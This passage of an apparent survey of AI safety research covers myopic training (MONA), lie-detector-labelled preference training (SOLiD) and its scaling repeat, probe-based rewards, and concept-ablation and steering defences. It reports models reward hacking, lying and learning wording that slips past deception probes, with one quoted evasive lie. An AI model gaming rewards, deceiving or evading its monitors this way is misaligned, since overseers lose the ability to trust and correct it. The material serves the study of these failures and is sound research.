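MONA gives up any strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, puzzled experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because strong players seemed to see some sense in the move after it was played. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to find out how far the program could surpass its overseer.

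A MONA agent should be able to surpass the overseer to some extent, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

In the two language-model environments, MONA lowered only the measured reward, and the programs improved. But the researchers had designed these environments so that hacking would earn more reward. They had tried more realistic tasks, but at the time they could not get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well on language models, with or without MONA. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for current systems and regarded MONA as preparation for much more capable ones.

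Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance either. Suppose an agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. The short-sighted agent did better by luck, and it could just as easily take the first step of a reward hack because that step happened to score well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks.

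### When the approval can be gamed

The approval has to depend on how good an action looks, not on what it achieves. In a variant of the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by nationality. Hacking had returned, even though training still optimised only one step ahead.

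A very accurate forecast can cause the same problem. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a summary will score, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will succeed. Farquhar and colleagues think overseers are safest asking whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, though this also restricts the model most. They expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action is likely to be if the model carries on. An overseer who runs the task to the end and bases approval on the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

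Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in 2020 that a person's approval contains a prediction of the future, and that the person can be fooled into predicting wrongly. In Filan's version of the example, an AI is writing a book that will turn out to be propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a book that will sell well, and approves. Filan concluded that the danger arises when the overseer can see that a plan will lead to an attractive result but can't see that it gets there by bad means. An overseer who sees neither has no reason to approve the plan, and one who sees both will reject it. Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in this way, but expected such cases to be rare when a person thinks the plan through.

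MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. A model can still flatter the overseer or make a useless action look valuable. In the coding environment, some models wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs. Shorter steps leave less room for such tricks, and the researchers think single-step hacks are generally easier to detect, though developers would still need an overseer good enough to detect them.

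### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval. The proof concerns what training rewards and does not establish how the trained model chooses its actions.

Language models can learn to compute ahead even when trained on a short-term objective. Their initial training scores one token at a time, but *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that a model trained on artificial data learned to compute information early for use on later tokens. On ordinary text, most of the information that helped with later tokens also helped with the current one, though computing ahead mattered more in larger models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found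 that models trained on path-finding problems carried considerable information about tokens well ahead, while on text from a formal grammar, planning extended only a few tokens ahead.

This evidence is indirect because standard training isn't strictly myopic. The error on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. MONA has a similar limitation. A single step can be a whole summary or program, and the reward for it encourages planning within the step. A model that learns to plan within a step might also plan across steps.

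The more serious case is a model that already has long-term aims. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a model's goals may differ from its reward, and that a model might reason about its situation and choose an action that commits its later selves to those goals. If the action looks good to the overseer, it gets as much reward as an innocent one. On its alignment blog, OpenAI makes a related distinction between a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Under MONA, these two models get the same reward as long as they act alike.

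In a further experiment, the researchers started MONA from a Camera Dropbox agent that hacked openly in every episode, and training removed the hacking about as quickly as it had taught the intended behaviour from scratch. This does not show that MONA would correct a deceptively aligned model, because the reward could act on the agent's open hacking, whereas such a model would give it nothing to correct. Lindner accordingly described MONA as mostly a method for cases where the reward itself encourages bad behaviour, not for cases where a model has bad aims that training never rewarded.

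An internal check could help with those cases if it showed whether the model was choosing actions for consequences the overseer had not considered. The check would have to trace how the model uses its predictions, not just find them, as with the imitator of a far-sighted person.

MONA could in turn make such a check safer to train on. It removes much of the reward for multi-step plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and in the earlier toy example a penalty on the probe's reading worked when nothing else rewarded the bad behaviour. Developers could also keep the check out of training and use it to audit the finished model, since MONA's reward needs no internal readings. No published experiment appears to have tested either combination.

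## Labelling training data with a lie detector

MONA doesn't use internal readings. Cundy and Gleave tested a cautious way of using them, called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), in which a lie detector influences only the labels on the training data. The detector looks for deception itself, not for a property such as myopia that would remove the reason to deceive. A model can therefore still gain by lying if the detector misses the lie, so SOLiD is a direct test of the objection that this kind of training teaches evasion.

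### The protocol

In preference learning, labellers compare two responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Labellers who can't check a response may well prefer a false one. Cundy explains in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that a deceptive response has fewer constraints, since it can claim to have solved a problem that the model can't solve. A careful reviewer might notice the false claim, but reviewing one long record of a coding agent's work could cost thousands of dollars.

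In SOLiD, expert labellers, who strongly prefer the truth, judge a small part of the data. A probe fitted to their labels then selects which of the other responses also go to the experts. The rest go to cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers could end up with this arrangement unintentionally. Alerting ordinary labellers to responses that need a closer look would have the same effect.

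The data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each conversation gives an AI assistant several facts, at least one of them awkward, followed by a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies this and adds that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the facts in the conversation directly contradict it.

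Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to fit the probe and set its threshold, held back another 5% for the final evaluation, and trained on the remaining 58,500 pairs. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of the response. The model was usually Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The probe runs on the original model and finishes before preference training begins. The model being trained can therefore evade the probe only through what it writes, which is the semantic evasion described earlier.

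### What a lie is worth

Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with a fixed rule. A lie that the detector misses is worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it catches −1. The probability that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth is

P = e^R(lie) ÷ (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

where R is the value of each answer. For an undetected lie this gives e² ÷ (e² + e), or 73%. For a caught lie it gives e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e), or 12%. The 2025 paper prints 5% for the caught lie, which doesn't follow from its own values. It would require a gap of 3 between the two answers, which is the gap between an undetected lie and a caught one, whereas the gap between a caught lie and the truth is 2. A summary of the work from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work, has the right figure. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), labellers preferred the truth to a caught lie 88%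 of the time.

Suppose a model lies without any idea of which lies the detector will catch. If the detector's true positive rate is t, the model's expected reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

If a model can't tell which of its lies will be caught, its expected reward for lying is higher than the 1 it would get for telling the truth only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, the expected reward for lying is 0.29, so the model should be honest.

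A model that learns which lies get past the detector can do much better, earning a reward of 2 per lie if they all do. If a share s of its lies pass, its expected reward is 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1, which is more than 1 once s is above two thirds. Against the 57% detector, 43% of lies pass anyway, so the model has to raise that share to 67%. Against a detector that catches 95%, it has to raise the share from 5% to 67%.

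The model has to learn this from the labelled data, which contains fewer examples of successful lies as the detector improves. In 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, and one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

The same sums show why developers would want a detector instead of random spot checks. In Cundy and Gleave's realistic example, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. Experts label 3,000 responses and find 300 lies, enough to fit a rough probe with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. The probe flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful responses, and labelling these brings the experts' total to 18,000. If the experts had instead checked 18,000 responses at random, they would have caught 15% of the lies. A lie would then be worth 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 (the paper prints 1.475, which is also more than 1), so training would reward lying. With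 the detector, a lie is worth −0.4, so the same spending discourages lying as long as the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.

### What decided whether models became honest

Cundy and Gleave trained some models with DPO and others with GRPO. With DPO, the model learns from the labelled pairs and writes no answers during training. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The model in training then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them.

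The results differed widely among three of the trained models. Each model answered 100 prompts, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were lies.

| Algorithm | True positive rate in labelling | Expected reward for lying blindly | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The second model shows that evasion is a danger. Lying indiscriminately would have earned it much less reward than telling the truth, yet it lied almost every time, so it must have learned which lies the detector missed. The original model lied in 22% of its answers, often in conversations where, according to the context, someone had compromised the assistant and was forcing it to lie.

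Detector accuracy had the clearest effect. With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught 60 to 70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. A reader of *Avoiding AI Deception* objected that the share of lies caught (the true positive rate) is a poor measure of accuracy, since a detector that flags everything catches 100%. The reply was that a developer's budget for following up flags limits the false positive rate, which determines the true positive rate. The experiments used the same probe and changed only its threshold. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. Raising the false positive rate tenfold therefore took GRPO from mostly deceptive models to mostly honest ones. At the higher rate, developers would have to pay experts to review both the extra false alarms and the extra lies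 caught.

The choice of algorithm mattered because GRPO lets a model explore. If one of its eight answers is a vague lie that the reward model scores highly, the update makes similar answers more likely, and the next batch will contain more of them. A model trained with DPO sees only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, so it gets no feedback on how a differently worded lie would have scored. It can still learn that labellers sometimes prefer lies. If it lied as often as they preferred lies, its deception rate would be 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t, where t is the detector's true positive rate. That gives about 23% with the 82% detector, but the actual rate was 15%. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at what Cundy and Gleave consider realistic true positive rates, although it reached 65% with the weakest detectors.

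In a further experiment, Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by training it on the exact values of the answers, so that it learned directly which lies the detector had caught. Models trained against this reward model needed a more accurate detector before they became honest. The reward model correctly identified about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the trained model's rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubted that such a modest change in the reward model could explain such a large drop. The break-even point may explain some of the drop, because a small fall in the share of lies that get through can turn lying from a gain into a loss.

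Cundy and Gleave applied the KL penalty relative to the original model after training it on the labellers' preferred answers. When the detector caught only about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced deception from as much as 95% to about 25%. When the penalty was very weak, the model ended up beginning every answer with a stage direction about responding with caution, then reporting what "initial reports suggest" and giving an approximate figure. With a detector that caught 91% of lies, the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

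Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors with a true positive rate above 90%, algorithms that explore less, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model. The last two have drawbacks. Algorithms like GRPO, which explore more, generally produce better models than DPO, and developers of reasoning models have been weakening the KL penalty or leaving it out. The result for detector accuracy is the most useful, because a developer can improve the detector without giving up much else.

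### How the lies got through

Cundy and Gleave examined the probe's weaknesses using one conversation about a virtual museum. The assistant knows that an exhibit about a company's environmental record is fabricated, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The probe gave a plain lie a probability of deception above 0.999, and did the same when they translated the lie into Russian or rewrote it as a rhyme. When they made the lie true by adding "not" and changing a few other words, the probability fell almost to zero. The probe was therefore responding to the answer's meaning as well as its wording.

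Wording still affected the probe's scores enough to be exploited. Truthful answers in DolusChat often bring bad news, so Cundy and Gleave wrote a lie full of words like "unfortunately", and its score dropped to 0.07. A model trained with GRPO found better evasions. One of its answers avoided the visitor's question and falsely claimed that the company's environmental goals were part of its verified strategies and that the information needed no independent verification. The probe gave this answer a score of 0.0006.

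Most answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored well above the truthful answers. A lower threshold would have exposed them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The DPO model's answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers. Because models can adapt to the monitor used in labelling, Cundy and Gleave also recommend checking the finished model with a separate monitor kept out of the process.

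### The repeat with larger models

In 2025 it was unclear whether larger models would evade the detector more or less often. Detectors work better on larger models, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But larger reward models should also need fewer examples to learn which lies get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO to train models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

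In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They replaced GRPO with CISPO, a variant that works better with slightly outdated responses, and stored the original model's weights at low precision so that the largest model would fit on one machine. A fixed KL penalty lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted the penalty during training to keep every model at the same distance from its reference model. This distance was about twice the final distance reported for Olmo 3, an open model, so the limit was not unusually strict.

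Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were lies and scored below a fixed threshold of 0.999. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. This decline with model size was reliable for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With weaker detectors, it was marginally significant and depended on the largest model, which they had trained once at each setting. The Qwen models showed the same trend with the two most accurate detectors, but no significant trend when the detector caught 70% of lies or fewer.

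Using a larger model doesn't make up for a weak detector. In a variant where the models were trained on their own answers, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a 60% detector lied in 78% of its answers, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 64% detector lied in 84%.

The improvement with size also comes partly from the larger models being more honest to begin with. The smallest original models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they tended to make up facts, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much the final rate of undetected deception depended on the reference model's rate and how much on the reward model's preference for undetected lies. The two had similar effects in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. With less accurate detectors, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly,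 as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the larger reference models were honest enough to outweigh this. The trend is therefore encouraging for developers who start from an honest model. It is weaker evidence about a capable model that is already inclined to deceive, because the KL penalty would keep that model close to its dishonest starting point.

The repeat also used a stricter judge, which counted lies of omission more consistently. On one 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, the judge classed 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. The verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a person who labelled these without seeing either verdict agreed with the new one on 28. The old judge tended to miss the kind of evasive answers that this training encourages, so the 2025 figures for deceptive models may be too low.

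The researchers also checked whether applying the probe to the original model's activations had made the results look better than they were. They trained new probes on the activations of the finished 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and measured undetected deception again. The results matched to within the normal variation between runs. This supports the reported figures, but it also means that the new probes caught no more of the remaining lies than the old ones. In the harmfulness experiments described earlier, a refitted probe still worked on models that had evaded the original probe, but here the models evaded detection through the text they produced.

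### Doing without the experts

Developers can save more money by rejecting every flagged answer instead of sending it to an expert, a method Cundy and Gleave call SOLiD-Defer. For 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would save 48,600 expert labels. Experts then label only the data used to fit the probe.

False alarms are now a danger because they affect the training. A truthful answer that the detector flags gets the same −1 reward as a caught lie, so the model has an incentive to make even its honest answers pass the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's first test, deception rose again when the detector's true positive rate was about 95%, mostly because one model lied much more than the others. They suspected that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector.

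Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect. SOLiD-Defer produced about as much undetected deception as the full protocol, roughly 10 to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The two methods differ only in how they treat false alarms, which were rare. Even at a threshold low enough to catch every lie, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter model flagged only 10.3% of truthful answers.

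Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried a much worse detector, which flagged about half of all truthful answers, and SOLiD-Defer still matched the full protocol. If u is the false positive rate, a truthful answer is worth 1 − 2u on average. With u at 50% and a true positive rate of 99%, the truth is worth 0 and a blind lie −0.97, so the truth still scores higher. When the detector flags both answers in a pair, they have the same value and the preference between them is random, which adds noise to the training without favouring lies. Another possible explanation, which they suggest but did not test, is that the detector may flag clearly honest answers less often than ambiguous ones, which would push the model towards clear honesty. In their summary, they still advise using SOLiD-Defer only when false alarms are rare.

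### Detectors trained on other data

In the experiments so far, the detector was trained on the same kind of conversation it then labelled. A developer may have no labelled lies from the task at hand and may have to use a detector trained on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried training the detector on two other datasets. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which the instructions pressure a model to lie, for instance as a company's spokesperson. TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false.

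When set to catch the same share of lies, these detectors led to about as much undetected deception as the original one, but they raised many more false alarms. At a true positive rate of 90%, the detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. For Llama, the detector trained on MASK flagged 3.7% and the one trained on TrueFalseFacts 14%. For Qwen, detectors trained on MASK flagged between 43% and 67%. With about 55,000 truthful answers in the training data, experts would needlessly review about 165 with the best Llama detector and as many as 37,000 with the worst Qwen detector, which would save them very little work.

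A developer would also have trouble setting the threshold. Measuring the true positive rate on a new task requires known lies from that task, which the developer lacks. A threshold that catches 90% of lies in MASK may catch a different share on another task, and the 2025 results show that a drop in that share from 90% to 70% can turn an honest model into a deceptive one.

Before reading the activations, the researchers added a short exchange in which the user asks whether the assistant responded truthfully and the assistant answers "Yes". This greatly improved the Llama detector trained on TrueFalseFacts but made the Qwen detectors somewhat worse.

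A detector can also fail on familiar conversations if the answers come from a different source than the ones it was trained on. The answers in DolusChat came from other companies' models, and they are short and neat. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a second version of the data with answers from the model they were going to train. They got most of the lies by instructing the model to deceive, used a judge to confirm which answers were lies, and then removed the instruction. A detector trained on the pre-written answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at high true positive rates. Training the detector on the model's own answers reduced these false alarms. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they were then about as rare as in the original setup, up to a true positive rate of 90%.

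This matters because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. In March 2026, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, also from FAR.AI, still described it as an open question whether lie detectors are practical for statements the model didn't generate. The repeat suggests that a detector can work well on such statements but not on the model's own writing. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to invest in varied, representative data for the detector before anything else.

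### Lies that nobody asked for

Some of the lies in the second version of the data came from models that had not been told to deceive. These are closer to the deception that developers worry about, and the detector missed almost all of them. It flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. The detector nearly always scored an instructed lie higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt, but it did so for uninstructed lies between 53% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

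Only 271 such lies came from the smaller model and 122 from the larger one, and they were subtle. Most misled by leaving something out, using a euphemism or inventing a surrounding detail. Some of the labels are doubtful. In one case a religious leader asks about the safety of donation shipments, and in the supposed lie the model admits that explosives had passed through undetected, using nearly the same words as the truthful answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Even so, the high accuracy that SOLiD depends on comes mainly from lies that someone told a model to write.

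AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern in other tests. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four kinds of detector got better at detecting lies that researchers had prompted as the models became more capable. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs and lie about them. Detectors may therefore improve with scale on the lies that are easy to collect without improving as much on the ones that matter most. Anthropic adds that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

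The training was also simpler than it would be in practice. Every comparison set a truthful answer against a deceptive one, whereas real labellers mostly compare answers that differ in usefulness, style and many other ways. DolusChat doesn't measure how helpful an answer is, so the experiments can't show whether a model kept honest in this way would still be helpful. Preference learning is also becoming a smaller part of post-training, as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check.

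None of the experiments used reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Developers could monitor that text too, but Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that long reasoning could make deception harder for a probe to detect.

The lies in DolusChat all contradict facts that appear in the conversation. A monitor that only read the conversation could spot them easily, and the researchers expect it to do better than a probe. Probes should be most useful when the text contains no sign of the deception, as with the hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth and colleagues want to test probes in such settings next.

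## Probe readings as rewards, and concepts removed during fine-tuning

In SOLiD, the lie detector labelled the data before the model began to learn. In Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact), probe scores were the main part of the reward throughout training. Other methods use no score and instead change the model's activations while it learns.

### Rewarding corrections with a probe

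Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. To get labels, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out every checkable claim in Gemma's answers and look it up on the web. Gemini checked about 5 million claims and found 23% of them unsupported.

The researchers used these labels to fit two probes for monitoring. One locates claims in the text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model to reconsider the claim. The model then writes a short passage that maintains, retracts or corrects it.

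The researchers use the estimate that a claim is false only to select claims to reconsider. The reward comes from two other probes on the frozen copy described earlier, one for corrections and one for retractions. They fitted these two probes to Gemini's grades of earlier attempts.

A passage that was illegible, too long or badly formatted received a reward of −0.2. A passage that was vague, or that did something other than what it announced, received 0. The frozen model judged these qualities by reading the text. Any other correction received its probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The researchers multiplied the score for retractions by 0.65, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it. They trained for 360 steps with a small KL penalty.

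### Where the reduction came from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The probes monitor the model as it writes, the model drafts 32 passages for each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose the one to insert into the answer. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from passages that dealt with an error. The other 35 came from the effect of the inserted passages on the rest of the answer, because a model that has just corrected itself builds less on the mistake and makes later claims more carefully.

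Much of this reduction did not require the training. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. Without monitoring or corrections, the trained model made 15.8 false claims per answer, compared with 17.5 for the original, out of about 63 claims. The reward applied only to the passages about flagged claims, not to the first draft, so even this modest improvement was a side effect.

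The training had a larger effect on the behaviours it did reward. When the model had one attempt at each false claim the monitor caught, its rate of successful corrections rose from about 4% to 17%, and its rate of proper retractions from 13% to 36%. But the model also stopped defending true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. It stood by 29 to 43% of them before training and none afterwards. The reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim. These false alarms came up only about once per answer, and the 58% already counts the resulting changes as new errors.

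Simpler uses of the same material did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by 39% with the full monitoring system but did not improve the model's unaided answers, though the researchers evaluated only one run. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded the model using the written scores that Gemma gave its own passages, and the model hallucinated more. Computing the probe rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything on the web would have cost an estimated $344,000.

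The model kept most of its other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than a point. Its unaided answers contained as many claims as before, so it did not avoid errors by making fewer claims. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 comparisons, so the general quality of the writing was about the same. In about 3% of answers with inserted passages, however, one bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, the model wrongly denied knowing of the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* when asked about it, then went on discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

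### Whether the model gamed the probe

The grades from Gemini, which was not used to compute the reward, improved during training, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising when training ended. This suggests that the model did not merely learn to write passages that the probes misjudged, which would have raised its reward without improving the grades. However, Gemini had also produced the labels for the probes, using the same prompts, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

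The researchers also checked whether training had shifted the model's activations so that the probes no longer worked. They used the reward probes to help choose among 32 passages, reading the original model's activations in one test and the trained model's in another. About 55% of the chosen passages dealt with the error in both tests. The monitoring probes, which read the trained model directly, detected about 61% of its false claims, compared with 62% for the original model.

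Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that when the team trained the model too hard, it became incoherent before the probe's signal could be subverted. He said they never saw the signal subverted.

This is encouraging, because developers can easily see incoherence and stop, whereas a model that has learned to fool its probe may look like a success. But the team did stop, so we don't know what further training would have done. The incoherence also shows that the reward had stopped pushing the model towards better writing, even if the model had not learned to fool the probe. A larger model, or one trained with a stronger KL penalty, might stay coherent for longer and have more time to learn how. McGrath gave no measurements and made no general claim from this case.

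The set-up also gave the model relatively little opportunity or incentive to game the reward. The model could influence the frozen copy only through its text, and nothing else in the training rewarded false claims. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, suggested in the interview that a competing incentive might change the result. McGrath agreed that it would be worth testing the method in a broader training process, where human raters like confident answers and can't always check them. That would be closer to the earlier toy example in which the unwanted behaviour earned reward.

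### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to address cases where a model learns more from its training data than its developers intended. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began giving malevolent answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. CAFT is meant to let a model learn the narrow task from the same training data without the broader change.

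1. Researchers find directions in activation space that represent the unwanted concept. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive on any one input.
2. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions.
3. The model learns the task with the concept missing.
4. After training, they stop removing it, and the model runs normally.

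If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, the second step replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the only concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the concept. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), CAFT also applies the projection in the backward pass, when training computes gradients. The gradient that passes back through this point in the network therefore doesn't push the updates to strengthen or weaken the concept.

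CAFT can work on insecure code only if a model can learn the coding task without becoming malevolent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides evidence that this is possible. The researchers saved copies of several models at intervals over 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning of the task before any misalignment appeared. One run of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had learned 96.6% of the skill by step 24 and still showed no misalignment. Developers could stop training at that point instead of using CAFT. According to the paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment than early stopping does, but it requires interpretability work on each new model.

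CAFT did less well in a broader comparison. Riché and colleagues tested it in nine settings, using five families of models. In each setting, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and one it should not. For example, one dataset contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was meant to learn to speak French without becoming broadly misaligned. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering (described below) or inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, and developers drop that request after training. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied between settings.

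The choice of test may explain part of the difference. Riché and colleagues point out that some tests treat a narrow bad habit as the wanted trait and its general form as the unwanted one. One such test checks whether a model learns to write insecure code without becoming generally malevolent. Any method that limits generalisation will do well on these tests, even if it limits wanted and unwanted generalisation alike.

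### Supplying the trait instead

Preventative steering, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, does nearly the opposite of CAFT. During fine-tuning, developers add a persona vector representing the unwanted trait to the model's activations, then remove it when training ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. Researchers can generate both sets of responses automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

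Suppose the training data contain flattering answers, and fitting them requires a value of 5 along the sycophancy direction, where the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would change the parameters until the model reached 5. If developers add a vector that contributes 4 along this direction during training, the parameters only need to supply the remaining 1. When the developers remove the vector after training, the model has a value of 1 instead of 5.

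In practice the suppression is partial. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on either sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the rate of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy reached only 28% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 60% and 76% on the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three, and at 95% on Llama. Within any one set of runs, changing the steering strength shifted MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points.

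The steering also changed behaviour it was not meant to affect. As the hallucination steering increased, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. Much of this drop may have come from reversing damage done by the fine-tuning, since training on hallucinated answers had made the models much less likely to refuse. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects, and on Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones suggest that steering with a persona vector can affect more than the trait it is named after.

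One of Riché and colleagues' settings shows why supplying a trait can work better than removing it. Every training answer was in French, encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. The researchers wanted the model to learn the French but not the cipher. No model could fit these answers without using the cipher, so if the concept is removed, training will still push the model to find another way to produce it. If something else supplies the cipher during training, there is less pressure on the model to learn it.

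The results were broadly consistent with this. Across this setting and two others where prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait, CAFT did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, one of the weakest methods. Preventative steering worked in two of the three settings, and Riché and colleagues' own method worked in all three. They train a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attach it to the model during fine-tuning, and discard it afterwards.

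Developers may not need the model's internals to defend against emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five defences, including steering with an "evil" persona vector. The best overall was mixing in ordinary training examples, chosen because an aligned model and a misaligned model differed in how well they predicted them.

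### Not fighting the gradient

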